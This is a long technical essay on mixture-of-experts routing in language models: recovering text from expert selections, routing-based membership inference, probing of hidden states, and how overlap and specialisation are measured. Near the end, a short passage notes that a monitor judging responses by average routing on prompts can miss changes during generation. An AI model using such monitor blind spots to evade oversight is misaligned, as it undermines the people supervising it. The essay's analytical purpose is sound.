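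It is also unclear whether the theorem covers the hidden states of MoE models. Nikolaou and colleagues list gpt-oss, Mixtral and several others as having real-analytic activation functions, but their list doesn't cover the router's top-k step. When a selection changes, different experts contribute to the hidden state, so it can jump. The computation is smooth as long as the selections stay fixed, so collisions may well be just as rare, but this would need its own proof. The collision tests used only models without experts. Rounding the weights of those models to four or eight bits caused no collisions, but a selection is much coarser than this rounding, since it reduces 2,880 numbers to one of 35,960 sets.

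### Privacy

Nuriyev and Kulp conclude that operators should consider per-token expert selections as sensitive as the text itself. An operator who deletes a prompt but keeps its routing record has not fully deleted the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues similarly argue that stored hidden states should be subject to the same data-protection rules as the prompts.

Routing can also help identify the texts used for fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised data. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, using three MoE models and three kinds of text. Adding each expert's average routing weight to the evidence from the model's outputs raised the share of fine-tuning texts detected by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of other texts. For OLMoE on arXiv papers, the share rose from 86.9% to 95.3%.

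Freezing the router during fine-tuning made little difference. Tan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the hidden states and that the router exposes part of this change. Some of the effect remained when they used only expert selections. Because the method needs only averages over each text, summarising a routing record does not necessarily make it safe to share.

### Recoverable words and organisation by meaning

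Hayashi and colleagues cite the 91.2% as confirmation that routing patterns "encode rich semantic content". This is true in a weak sense, because the words of a text largely determine its topic, task and language. A program could reconstruct the text from the routing and then classify it, probably with little loss of accuracy, since nine out of ten tokens would be correct.

But words could also be recovered from routing that had nothing to do with meaning. Suppose a model assigned each vocabulary item four random experts at every layer, regardless of context, much like the hash routing in DeepSeek's first few layers. Three such layers would almost certainly give each of the 201,088 tokens a unique combination of experts. A lookup table could then recover every word, which is better than 91.2%. Yet "doctor" would, on average, share no more experts with "physician" than with "gravel", and "bank"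 would have the same experts whether it meant a riverbank or a financial institution. Successful reconstruction therefore can't show that similar meanings lead to similar routing.

What matters is how easily a decoder can extract the meaning. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages, which contain a great deal of information about an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The paper defines usable information relative to a class of predictors:

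usable information = uncertainty without the record − uncertainty with it

where both terms are the lowest that any predictor in the class can achieve. If the class includes every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If it includes only weighted sums, an encrypted message has almost no usable information about its contents. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear form.

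Researchers disagree about whether probes should be simple. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) argues that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn as well as on the representations it is given. It recommends also testing the probe on a control task, such as predicting a random label assigned to each word, which the probe can learn only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer networks of similar accuracy. Nuriyev and Kulp's single-token decoder would have poor selectivity, because it identifies 63.1% of tokens correctly and so could also give the correct random label for at least 63.1% of them.

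Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the strongest probe available, because a weak one underestimates how much information a representation contains. But they prove that if every sentence has a unique representation, the representation contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. They accept that measuring total information is therefore a poor reason for probing, and that researchers need a better definition of "ease of extraction". The strongest probe is suited to studying privacy, where the concern is what an observer could learn with enough effort, but a simple probe is more informative about how routing is organised.

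A simple probe isn't enough by itself, though. Under random hash routing, the words typical of medicine would still have their own pattern of experts, and a weighted sum of expert shares could detect that pattern over a long text. The probe would then identify the topic even though the routing ignored meaning. It is therefore also necessary to compare the probe with an equally simple classifier of the text.

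Pimentel and colleagues made this kind of comparison for BERT, an early language model that represents words in context. They measured how much more information BERT's representations gave than a control based only on the word itself. For part-of-speech tags, BERT's estimate was higher than the control's in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in every language, but by at most 12%. A context-dependent representation can therefore score well on a linguistic task mainly because it identifies the word, and the same could be true of routing.

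## The part of the hidden state the router sees and the part it does not

The expert selections of gpt-oss-20b are enough to recover nine out of ten tokens in a short text. This seems hard to reconcile with what Ye and colleagues report for the same model and five others, that most of the information about token identity lies in the router-blind part of the hidden state. That part cannot affect the expert selection at that layer.

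### Probing both parts in six models

Ye and colleagues split each hidden state using singular value decomposition of the router matrix, a standard procedure that finds perpendicular directions spanning the router's rows. It needs no training or tuning, which leaves little room to dispute the split. The researchers then trained probes on about 2 million tokens of web text to find out what each part contains.

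The visible part predicted the top-scoring expert at its own layer about 99% of the time. This mainly serves as a check on the method, since the visible part determines the choice. At the next layer, its accuracy fell to about 35%, well below that of the blind part. Ye and colleagues therefore describe a hand-off in which experts turn blind content into the signal for the next router.

They also probed both parts for the language of the text, the identity of the token and its position in the sequence. They scored each probe by normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about a label that the probe removes. For token identity, they used only the 100 most common tokens. Probes scored higher on the blind part for all three features, at every layer of every model. The gap was widest in the middle layers, where the visible part contained very little of this information.

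The result for language fits Bandarkar and colleagues' observation that middle layers route translations similarly. They also found that promoting experts specialised in non-English languages only made performance worse. Ye and colleagues conclude more broadly that routing bypasses surface features through most of the network.

### Did the probes allow for size?

The two parts differ enormously in size, as the counts for the six models show.

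| Model | Dimensions of the hidden state | Visible dimensions (at most) | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 6.3% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3.1% |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 1.1% |

Ye and colleagues normalise the mutual information, which makes it possible to compare labels with different numbers of values but does not correct for the size of the probe's input. They mention no other correction. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe on the part the router does not see had 89 times as many input dimensions as the probe on the part it sees.

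The difference in size between the two parts could by itself produce a large gap in probe accuracy. Suppose that each of OLMoE's 2,048 dimensions separates two languages by 0.1 standard deviations, and that their random variation is independent. A probe on any 64 of them would then identify the language about 66% of the time, while a probe on the other 1,984 would be right about 99% of the time. The small part that the router sees would appear to carry little information about language, even though each of its dimensions separates the languages as well as any other.

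A trained router's weights are largest on the coordinates where the hidden state already has large values, so its directions are not typical of directions in general. A fair test would therefore compare the visible part with other summaries of the hidden state that have the same number of dimensions. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* does this for a modified MoE design with a separate routing state of 128 numbers. Its controls include 128 random directions, the 128 directions in which hidden states vary most, and a 128-dimensional set chosen to predict the label. Ye and colleagues report no such control for language, token identity or position.

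The gap widens in the middle layers even though the two parts keep the same proportions throughout a model, so size cannot explain the trend. This is good evidence that routers in the middle layers depend less on surface features than those at either end. There is much weaker evidence that they specifically exclude these features, rather than picking up little information of any kind.

### An equally small summary of the hidden state

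*Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* compares how well two equal-sized summaries of the hidden state capture expert choice, rather than features of the text. One summary uses the router's own directions, leaving out the level common to all the logits. The other uses principal component analysis (PCA) to pick the same number of directions, those in which hidden states vary most. For each summary, a linear decoder with the same number of parameters learns to reconstruct the router logits.

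The table gives the share of selected experts that each decoder recovered on new text. It also gives R², the share of the variation in each summary that could be predicted from the same kind of summary one layer earlier.

| Model | Directions | Experts recovered, router | Experts recovered, PCA | R² for next layer, router | R² for next layer, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 31 | 99.9% | 79.8% | 0.542 | 0.855 |
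| OLMoE | 63 | 99.8% | 66.9% | 0.500 | 0.788 |
| Phi-tiny | 15 | 98.9% | 40.5% | 0.424 | 0.861 |
| IBM shared-expert model | 61 | 99.8% | 58.9% | 0.371 | 0.806 |

The router's near-perfect recovery follows from the arithmetic of a linear router, so the PCA scores are more informative. They are well above chance (25% for Granite and 10–13% for the others), but they show that the largest variations in the hidden state leave out much of what determines the routing.

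PCA summaries are easier to predict from layer to layer, probably because each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so large components tend to persist. A highly predictable summary can therefore still be a poor guide to routing. The same trade-off appeared within the router's own directions in OLMoE, where keeping only two of them raised R² from 0.487 to 0.695 but reduced the share of experts recovered from the predicted coordinates from 70% to 32%.

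These results also qualify Ye and colleagues' claim that the model keeps rewriting the signal that drives routing. Their evidence is that the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was 0.75–0.90 for the blind parts and much lower for the visible parts. But each router has its own directions, so the visible parts at two layers are projections onto different sets of directions, and the contrast may come largely from that difference. If the hidden state stayed exactly the same between two OLMoE layers whose routers had random directions, the expected similarity would be about 64/2,048 = 0.03 for the visible parts and 0.97 for the blind parts.

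*Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry* partly supports this explanation. It rotates each layer's router coordinates to make the same tokens' positions match as closely as possible across layers. A single linear rule for all pairs of neighbouring layers then explains 39–71% of the variation in the next layer's coordinates, compared with 3–22% without the rotation. (The top of this range is Phi-tiny's 0.707, which the paper does not reconcile with the 0.424 in the table.) The visible part at one layer evidently contains much information about routing at the next. Ye and colleagues' statement that it contains almost none is too strong, since their own figure of 35% is far above chance for a choice among 32 to 128 experts.

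The matched-rank comparison uses the expert choice as its target, so it does not show whether the router's directions favour meaning over wording. Testing that would require repeating the comparison with features of the text as targets. The nearest equivalent is Wang and colleagues' study of reasoning traces, in which router logits identified reasoning behaviours as well as a PCA summary of equal size did.

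### Paths through nine layers

Grouping tokens by their top expert at one layer of gpt-oss-20b gives only 32 groups, so each group is bound to contain different kinds of tokens. Lasy and colleagues found that individual experts respond to many unrelated topics. Ye and colleagues argue that the sequence of experts across layers is much more specific. They recorded the top expert at layers 8 to 16 for about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens, and grouped the tokens that had the same sequence across all nine layers.

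Some groups mixed languages. One contained "overseas" and two Chinese words that mean the same thing, 海外 and 境外. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word "grasa" (fat) and the Chinese word for blood lipids. A third contained the brand names Adidas, McDonald and 联想 (Lenovo). These groups show that routing can follow meaning across different spellings. But they are still compatible with the token-identity account, as is the similar routing of translations.

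Ye and colleagues write that the examples represent thousands of similar groups, but they do not report what share of the 10 million tokens belongs to such groups. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, and many of the tokens may have followed a path that no other token took.

Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) report figures in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* that make this plausible. They trained models with 24 layers of 16 experts and found frequent paths that mostly processed punctuation, people's names, time expressions or verbs of speech such as "said". From about 7 million tokens, they estimated the entropy of the paths in an ordinary MoE model at 22.2 bits. The estimate would be 22.7 bits if every token had a different path. Assuming the 22.2-bit figure covers complete paths, a large share of the tokens, probably most, followed a path that no other token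 did.

Much of this variety in paths may not affect the model's performance. Gu and colleagues also trained a version in which consecutive layers share a router, and limited it to the 500 paths most common early in training. It averaged 48.9% on benchmarks, compared with 48.7% without the limit. An observer could still use distinctions between paths, even those that hardly affect performance.

Coherent groups are also weak evidence by themselves, because dividing tokens nine times produces narrow groups whatever the divisions are based on. Ye and colleagues therefore clustered tokens separately by their visible parts, their blind parts and their whole hidden states. In each case, they used k-means to sort the tokens into 32 clusters at each of the nine layers, then grouped the tokens whose clusters matched at every layer. They drew 100 groups of each kind, discarded the roughly 5% that an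 automated scorer found uninterpretable, and counted the different vocabulary items among ten tokens from each remaining group.

| Basis of the clusters | Different vocabulary items per ten tokens |
|---|---|
| Visible part | 4.3 |
| Blind part | 1.1 |
| Whole hidden state | 1.4 |

Groups based on the blind part were mostly repetitions of a single token, while those based on the visible part contained different tokens with a common function. This is the paper's best evidence that the two parts are organised differently. It doesn't show that the visible part yields more coherent groups, since at least 95% of the groups of every kind passed the automated check. Ye and colleagues suggest that the loss of surface detail may explain why routing weights improved Li and Zhou's text embeddings, but they do not test this.

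The number of dimensions could have affected this test too. Reducing the hidden state to 32 dimensions loses detail, which tends to merge close neighbours, and these are often words with similar functions. Repeating the test with 32 random or PCA directions would show whether the result is specific to the router's directions. Group size also matters, because small groups tend to contain fewer different tokens, but the paper does not report it.

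### The same colon on different paths

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of context more directly by plotting the paths of 500 occurrences of the colon token through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some colons introduced a type annotation in code, some introduced a list or explanation, and some separated hours from minutes. The paths differed visibly between the three uses. Each expert had the same position in all three plots, so the layout does not explain the difference.

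The strict token-identity account cannot explain this result, but the router may need very little context to produce it. For example, a colon in a time follows a digit, and one in a type annotation usually follows a variable name. A table based on the current and previous tokens, like the one Lasy and colleagues built, might distinguish many of the cases. The paper gives no figure for how reliably the path identifies the colon's function.

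In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues report a broader effect of context. They shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 web texts and found that the routers assigned their top expert a lower probability on average. The texts contained the same tokens, so the drop must have come from their order.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) uses automated descriptions of hundreds of experts to argue that single experts can be interpreted, because each specialises in a narrow linguistic or semantic task, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. The paper disagrees with Ye and colleagues about the best unit of analysis, but both reject the idea that experts simply specialise in particular tokens or broad domains. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a good description, since an expert may reliably close brackets and also process other text that the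 description leaves out, as the mixed topics in Lasy and colleagues' study suggest.

### How selections can still reveal the words

Text reconstruction from routing is compatible with token identity being mainly in the blind part, because both parts of the hidden state can contain information about the same token. If the blind part identified the token with certainty and the visible part removed half of the uncertainty, probes would find token identity mainly in the blind part, but the routing would still reveal a lot about it.

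Measurements of actual routing support this explanation. Even in the middle layers, Lasy and colleagues' lookup table predicted a token's experts much better than chance, and matching tokens in the programs Hayashi and colleagues compared shared more experts than different tokens did. Only the visible part can affect which experts are selected, so it must contain information about the token. Ten tokens drawn at random from ordinary text would nearly all be different, so the cluster test's average of 4.3 different tokens means the visible part still groups tokens partly by identity.

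A second explanation is that the reconstruction used every layer, while each of Ye and colleagues' probes used one. Identifying a vocabulary entry takes 17.6 bits, so each of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers needs to supply only about 0.73 bits on average if the layers' information doesn't overlap. If the 100 tokens in Ye and colleagues' probe were equally common, 0.73 bits would be a normalised mutual information of 11%. The visible part could therefore seem to hold almost no information about the token at every layer and still identify it when all the layers are combined.

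Different routers can also reveal different directions. The 24 routers of gpt-oss-20b could together cover up to 24 × 31 = 744 directions, about a quarter of the hidden state's dimensions, if none overlapped. The 48 routers of Qwen3-30B-A3B have more than enough directions to cover all 2,048 dimensions of its hidden state.

Indirect evidence suggests that combining layers helps. Nuriyev and Kulp found that selections in the middle layers share relatively little information with those in early and late layers, so they probably add something new. In the study of reasoning traces, the probe did better with nine layers than with one, but no better with 15 than with nine. However, that probe predicted reasoning behaviours, and Nuriyev and Kulp did not test their decoders on subsets of layers, so it is unknown how much combining layers contributes to the 91%.

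The early layers probably contribute a large share. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, measured how directly the current token affects each router. A hidden state is the sum of the token's input embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MoE layers. If we treat the model's rescaling of that sum as a fixed factor, each router logit also splits into one contribution per component:

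logit = embedding's share + attention layers' share + MoE layers' share

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the routing, so Li and colleagues measured each component's influence by how much its contribution varies between experts. In OLMoE, the token embedding had a strong influence in the first two layers, which fell rapidly after that.

This method counts only the embedding's direct influence. An expert in the first layer can also pass information about the token to later routers through its output. In most layers, the outputs of earlier MoE layers had more influence on routing than those of attention. Token identity may therefore still affect routing in the middle layers, even though the embedding's direct contribution there is weak.

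Hayashi and colleagues' results and Lasy and colleagues' lookup table also suggest that routing depends on the token most strongly in the early layers. The evidence for the last layers is less consistent. Ye and colleagues used probes and found more surface information there than in the middle layers, but the lookup table's score rose only modestly between layers 12 and 20. A decoder might recover most tokens from the early layers alone, but this remains a conjecture, especially since the first seven layers of gpt-oss-20b carry largely the same information.

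The choice of decoder explains another part of the apparent conflict. The decoder that reached 91% also uses neighbouring tokens, so the single-token decoder, which recovered 63%, is a fairer comparison with Ye and colleagues' probes. That decoder is still nonlinear, and a linear one might do worse. Nuriyev and Kulp note that earlier work with logistic regression achieved only limited reconstruction, but that work inferred the routing from hardware measurements and used templated prompts. They report no score for a linear decoder on their own records, so the advantage of a nonlinear decoder is plausible but unmeasured.

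Nuriyev and Kulp have released their dataset and code, so the missing experiments should be fairly easy to run. Training linear and nonlinear single-token decoders separately on the early, middle and late layers would show which layers the information about words comes from and how much of it a linear decoder misses.

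## Different texts with the same experts, and similar texts with different ones

Most of a text's words can be recovered from its expert selections, but those selections can still be a poor guide to whether two texts are alike. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues argue that similarities in routing come from similarities in hidden states, and they describe three cases where these are not what a reader would expect. Other researchers have found small groups of experts that receive much of the routing in every subject. Classifiers can nevertheless recognise a text's task or domain from its routing, and much of the apparent conflict with these two findings comes from how the studies measure similarity.

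### One problem solved by many models

Wang and colleagues collected solutions by 60 language models to 30 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. They ran the solutions through three MoE models and recorded which experts were selected. To compare two solutions, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections in each, then computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets.

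Solutions to the same problem by different models had an expert overlap of about 60%. One model's solutions to different problems overlapped about as much, while its repeated attempts at the same problem overlapped far more. The pattern held at every layer and in all three readers. Wang and colleagues conclude that switching to another model's solution changes the experts used about as much as switching to a different problem.

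But the problem does affect the routing in these results. When the writer stayed the same, overlap was higher for solutions to the same problem than for solutions to different problems. Changing the writer lowered the overlap about as much as changing the problem did, so the routing reflects both. The study doesn't include pairs in which both change. If the overlap for such pairs were well below 60%, solutions to the same problem by different models would have something in common.

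Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, found traces of a writer's style in routing while trying to detect models trained on another model's output. For each of nine datasets, they trained one copy of OLMoE with the help of DeepSeek-R1 and one without. They then trained other MoE models to imitate the answers of R1 and of each copy, and compared how these imitators used their experts. In all nine cases, the copy trained with R1's help was the closer match to R1, a result that guessing would produce with a chance of 1 in 512. This is only indirect evidence of how a fixed model routes the text it reads, because the imitators were trained on each writer's text.

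### What an overlap score leaves out

An overlap of 60% is higher than it sounds, because two sets of equal size with this Jaccard similarity share 75% of their members. The level expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. If each contains a fraction q of a layer's experts, picked at random, the expected overlap is roughly

q / (2 − q)

The overlap expected by chance is 33% if each set contains half the experts and 60% if each contains three quarters. Wang and colleagues report no chance level, so the comparisons between conditions are more informative than the reported 60%.

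A classifier can be perfect even when the overlap is high. Suppose every solution to problem A mainly uses experts 1 to 20, and every solution to problem B mainly uses experts 1 to 15 and 21 to 25. The two sets share 15 of 25 experts, an overlap of 60%, yet a classifier that checks only expert 16 would never be wrong. The score also doesn't reflect how often each expert in the set runs. An expert with 4% of the selections in one text and 12% in another may count as shared, although a probe could use the difference. Even where no single expert differs clearly, many small differences can together distinguish the texts.

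A direct test would train a probe to identify the problem from some models' solutions, then test it on other models' solutions. Wang and colleagues do not report such a test. There is some reason to expect the probe to work, since Wang, Fayyaz and Peng found that experts associated with a reasoning behaviour in one dataset also help to identify that behaviour in others.

Another option is to compare each overlap with a baseline. Marsili and colleagues did this in their study of images because some kinds of object share experts with many others. They scored each pair by how far its overlap exceeded the two kinds' typical overlap with the rest.

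Some routing summaries discard the identity of the experts. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) finds only modest separation between the two kinds of prompt. Part of its evidence is that covering 80% of the routing takes 174 of the 256 experts across all layers for harmful prompts and 176 for benign ones. These counts could be equal even if the two kinds of prompt favoured quite different experts.

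Routers make fine distinctions between experts that receive broadly similar hidden states. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, described each expert by 128 main directions of the hidden states it receives. In six models, these directions differed about as much between experts as within a single expert's input. Yet in all 18 layers examined, the directions of the selected experts fitted a token's hidden state better than those of alternatives that were used equally often. At the median, the alternatives left 28% more of the hidden state unexplained. This doesn't show that the router follows meaning.

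### Similar prompts with different answers

Wang and colleagues tested Ling-mini on pairs of prompts, measuring the cosine similarity of the two texts' expert shares. Some pairs asked about different concepts in the same style, some asked about one concept in plain and in mathematical language, and some asked for solutions to competition problems in different languages. The paired prompts had nearly identical expert usage, but for some pairs the usage diverged once the model began to answer.

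The near-identical start is unsurprising if the paired prompts share most of their words. Suppose two 40-token prompts differ only in whether the last word is "French" or "German". The first 39 tokens have exactly the same routing, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The shares for the whole prompt therefore hardly differ, although the last word determines the language of the answer. The routing of the last token might still reveal that language. Wang and colleagues compared averages over the prompt and did not train a predictor, so their result doesn't rule out that the prompt's routing contains the relevant information.

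In a larger and more varied sample, routing in the prompt predicted routing in the answer fairly well. *ELDR* tested three models on two collections of requests, one covering code, mathematics, medicine and law, and the other covering many languages, with 1,000 requests for each combination of model and collection. The correlation between expert use in a request's prompt and in its answer averaged 0.69, compared with 0.18 for prompts paired with the answers to other requests.

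Much of that difference may arise because a randomly chosen answer is often on a different subject or in a different language. A correlation of 0.69 also leaves about half of the variance unexplained. The two studies are compatible if average routing on a prompt reflects the general kind of request but not small differences in wording that change the answer.

### Unrelated prompts in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b

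In the most surprising case, gpt-oss-20b used the same experts in its later layers to read a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and a Wikipedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts it used began to differ once it started answering the exam question.

To find out how general this is, Wang and colleagues ran a pruning test:

1. They ran the model on a single paragraph they had written themselves and counted how often each expert ran.
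2. In the last few layers, they kept only the 12 most-used experts out of 32.
3. They measured how much the model's prediction error rose on other texts.

Pruning the last two layers raised the error by less than 10% on prompts from four topics. The error rose substantially when the prompts were followed by answers, whether the answers came from gpt-oss-20b or another source. Experts that hardly mattered for processing the prompts were therefore important for the answers.

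Wang and colleagues call the effect on prompts negligible, but if the error was 3 to begin with, a 10% rise would increase perplexity from about 20 to 27. The test also doesn't show that routing is completely uniform, because a router can still choose four of the remaining 12 experts in 495 ways, and the other 22 layers keep all their experts. Nuriyev and Kulp also used prompt processing when they reconstructed text from this model's expert selections, although their web text probably lacked the chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's message and the start of the reply.

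Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is that gpt-oss-20b begins its replies in a fixed way. In both examples they print, the reply opens with the same formatting markers and then "We need to". If the final layers are already preparing this opening, their hidden states will be similar for any prompt, and so will the routing. Removing the chat template reduced the effect, which supports this explanation, but it fits tokens at the end of the prompt best. A token in the middle of the Wimbledon passage is followed by more of the passage, so it is less clear why its hidden state should reflect the reply.

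Not all MoE models show this effect. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-PT, which follows instructions but is not a reasoning model, showed no comparable collapse. Wang and colleagues pushed other models towards this collapse by repeating each input up to 12 times, which strengthens the direction that all the hidden states share. The models then routed unrelated texts to increasingly similar experts.

### A standing committee of experts

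Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, claim that most routing goes to a "standing committee" of experts regardless of subject. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains. At each layer, they averaged the last token's routing weights over each domain's questions and listed the experts with the highest averages, taking as many as the model selects per token. The average Jaccard similarity between two domains' lists was about 0.87 in all three models they tested.

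Committee members had to appear on the list in more than 80% of domains and rank high on average, with little variation between domains. Most committees had one to four members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight, compared with 6% under even use. In other layers and models, a single member received as little as 14%.

The researchers also measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all experts receive equal weight and close to 1 if one expert receives all of it. They suggest that larger pools make a few experts more dominant. But if the same k of E experts shared all the weight equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/E. As the pool grows, this value rises in nearly the same way as the measured one.

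| Model | Experts selected | Reported Gini coefficient | 1 − k/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

The choice of token probably accounts for much of the overlap between domains. MMLU prompts usually end with "Answer:", after which the model has to give a letter. If these prompts did too, all the routing weights were recorded at the same token and the same stage of the same task. Average routing would then probably be similar whatever the subject, but differences around that average could still be informative. Li and Zhou's one-word prompt also gave every text the same last token, and the routing weights at that token still ranked sentence pairs by similarity fairly well.

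The method relies on such differences. Before looking for a committee, Wang, Xu and colleagues keep only domains whose routing vectors form compact clusters, clearly separated from those of other domains. Domains in this study can therefore share many of their top experts and still be distinguished by their routing.

The committee also changes with the kind of text. The researchers repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web pages in ten languages and again found small committees. But in the 14 layers for which they list both, the committees for exam questions and web pages share one member in eight layers and none in the other six, so an observer could probably tell the two kinds of text apart by the committee alone.

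The model does seem to depend on committee members. Suppressing them in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered its MMLU accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and it often gave no answer. However, the researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts that are used equally often. They also found that committee members often process words such as "the" and "which", while technical terms are spread over many other experts. A probe for the subject could therefore rely on experts outside the committee.

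### Experts that prefer one domain

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, looked for such experts in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE, using television dialogue, MMLU and school mathematics. They scored each expert i on each domain D by

S = (1 − H) × A

where A is how often the expert runs on that domain and H measures the router's uncertainty about choosing it. They conclude that most experts are generalists and that a minority prefer one domain.

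The score is hard to interpret. An expert that always runs can score highly on all three domains, so only differences between domains indicate a preference. Although the definition associates high scores with specialisation, the paper treats unusually low scores as evidence of it. The words linked to these experts, such as "percent" for mathematics and "treaty" for MMLU, suggest that vocabulary explains part of the preference.

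Hu and colleagues then multiplied the domain experts' router scores by factors such as 1.2 or 0.8. In DeepSeek-MoE, accuracy on mathematics rose from 84.6% to 86.8% with the higher scores and fell to 81.3% with the lower ones. Accuracy in the other models changed in the same direction, but they report no comparison with randomly chosen experts.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* gives better evidence that experts can be shared between domains and still favor some of them. The paper identifies the most important 6.25% of neurons for each of nine kinds of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while different kinds shared 15–24%. Most experts contained important neurons for several kinds of text, but more for some kinds than for others.

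The researchers then selected the experts with unusually many neurons important to only one kind of text. On new samples, these experts received a larger share of the routing for that kind of text than for the others, by 3.7 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 13.5 in OLMoE and 26.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Wang, Xu and colleagues found standing committees in the last two of these models.

Part of this link is built in, because a neuron counts as more important if its expert runs more often. After the researchers adjusted for this, the correlation between an expert's neurons and its domain preference was weaker but still positive in every model.

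### Uses that these cases undermine

The results from Ling-mini and gpt-oss-20b count most directly against judging a whole response by the average routing on its prompt. A monitor that did this could miss a change that appears only when the model starts generating text. Similarly, developers who remove rarely used experts to save memory may delete ones the model needs for its answers if they count usage only on prompts.

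Expert overlap is also an unreliable test of whether two models' solutions use the same method, since a difference in style can lower the overlap as much as a different problem does. High overlap is not good evidence of a shared method either, because in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, matching experts do not even indicate that two prompts share a topic.

Whether prompt-based predictions are accurate enough depends on the consequences of errors. Systems that load experts into fast memory in advance must predict which ones a particular answer will use. *MELINOE* (2026) reports that such predictions often help only marginally because routing is too noisy, so it fine-tunes the model to make each prompt's use of experts more consistent. *ELDR* only has to group requests that are likely to share experts, and a wrong guess reduces speed somewhat without changing the output. *ELDR* reduced the median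 time per generated token by 5.4–14.5% on average across request rates.
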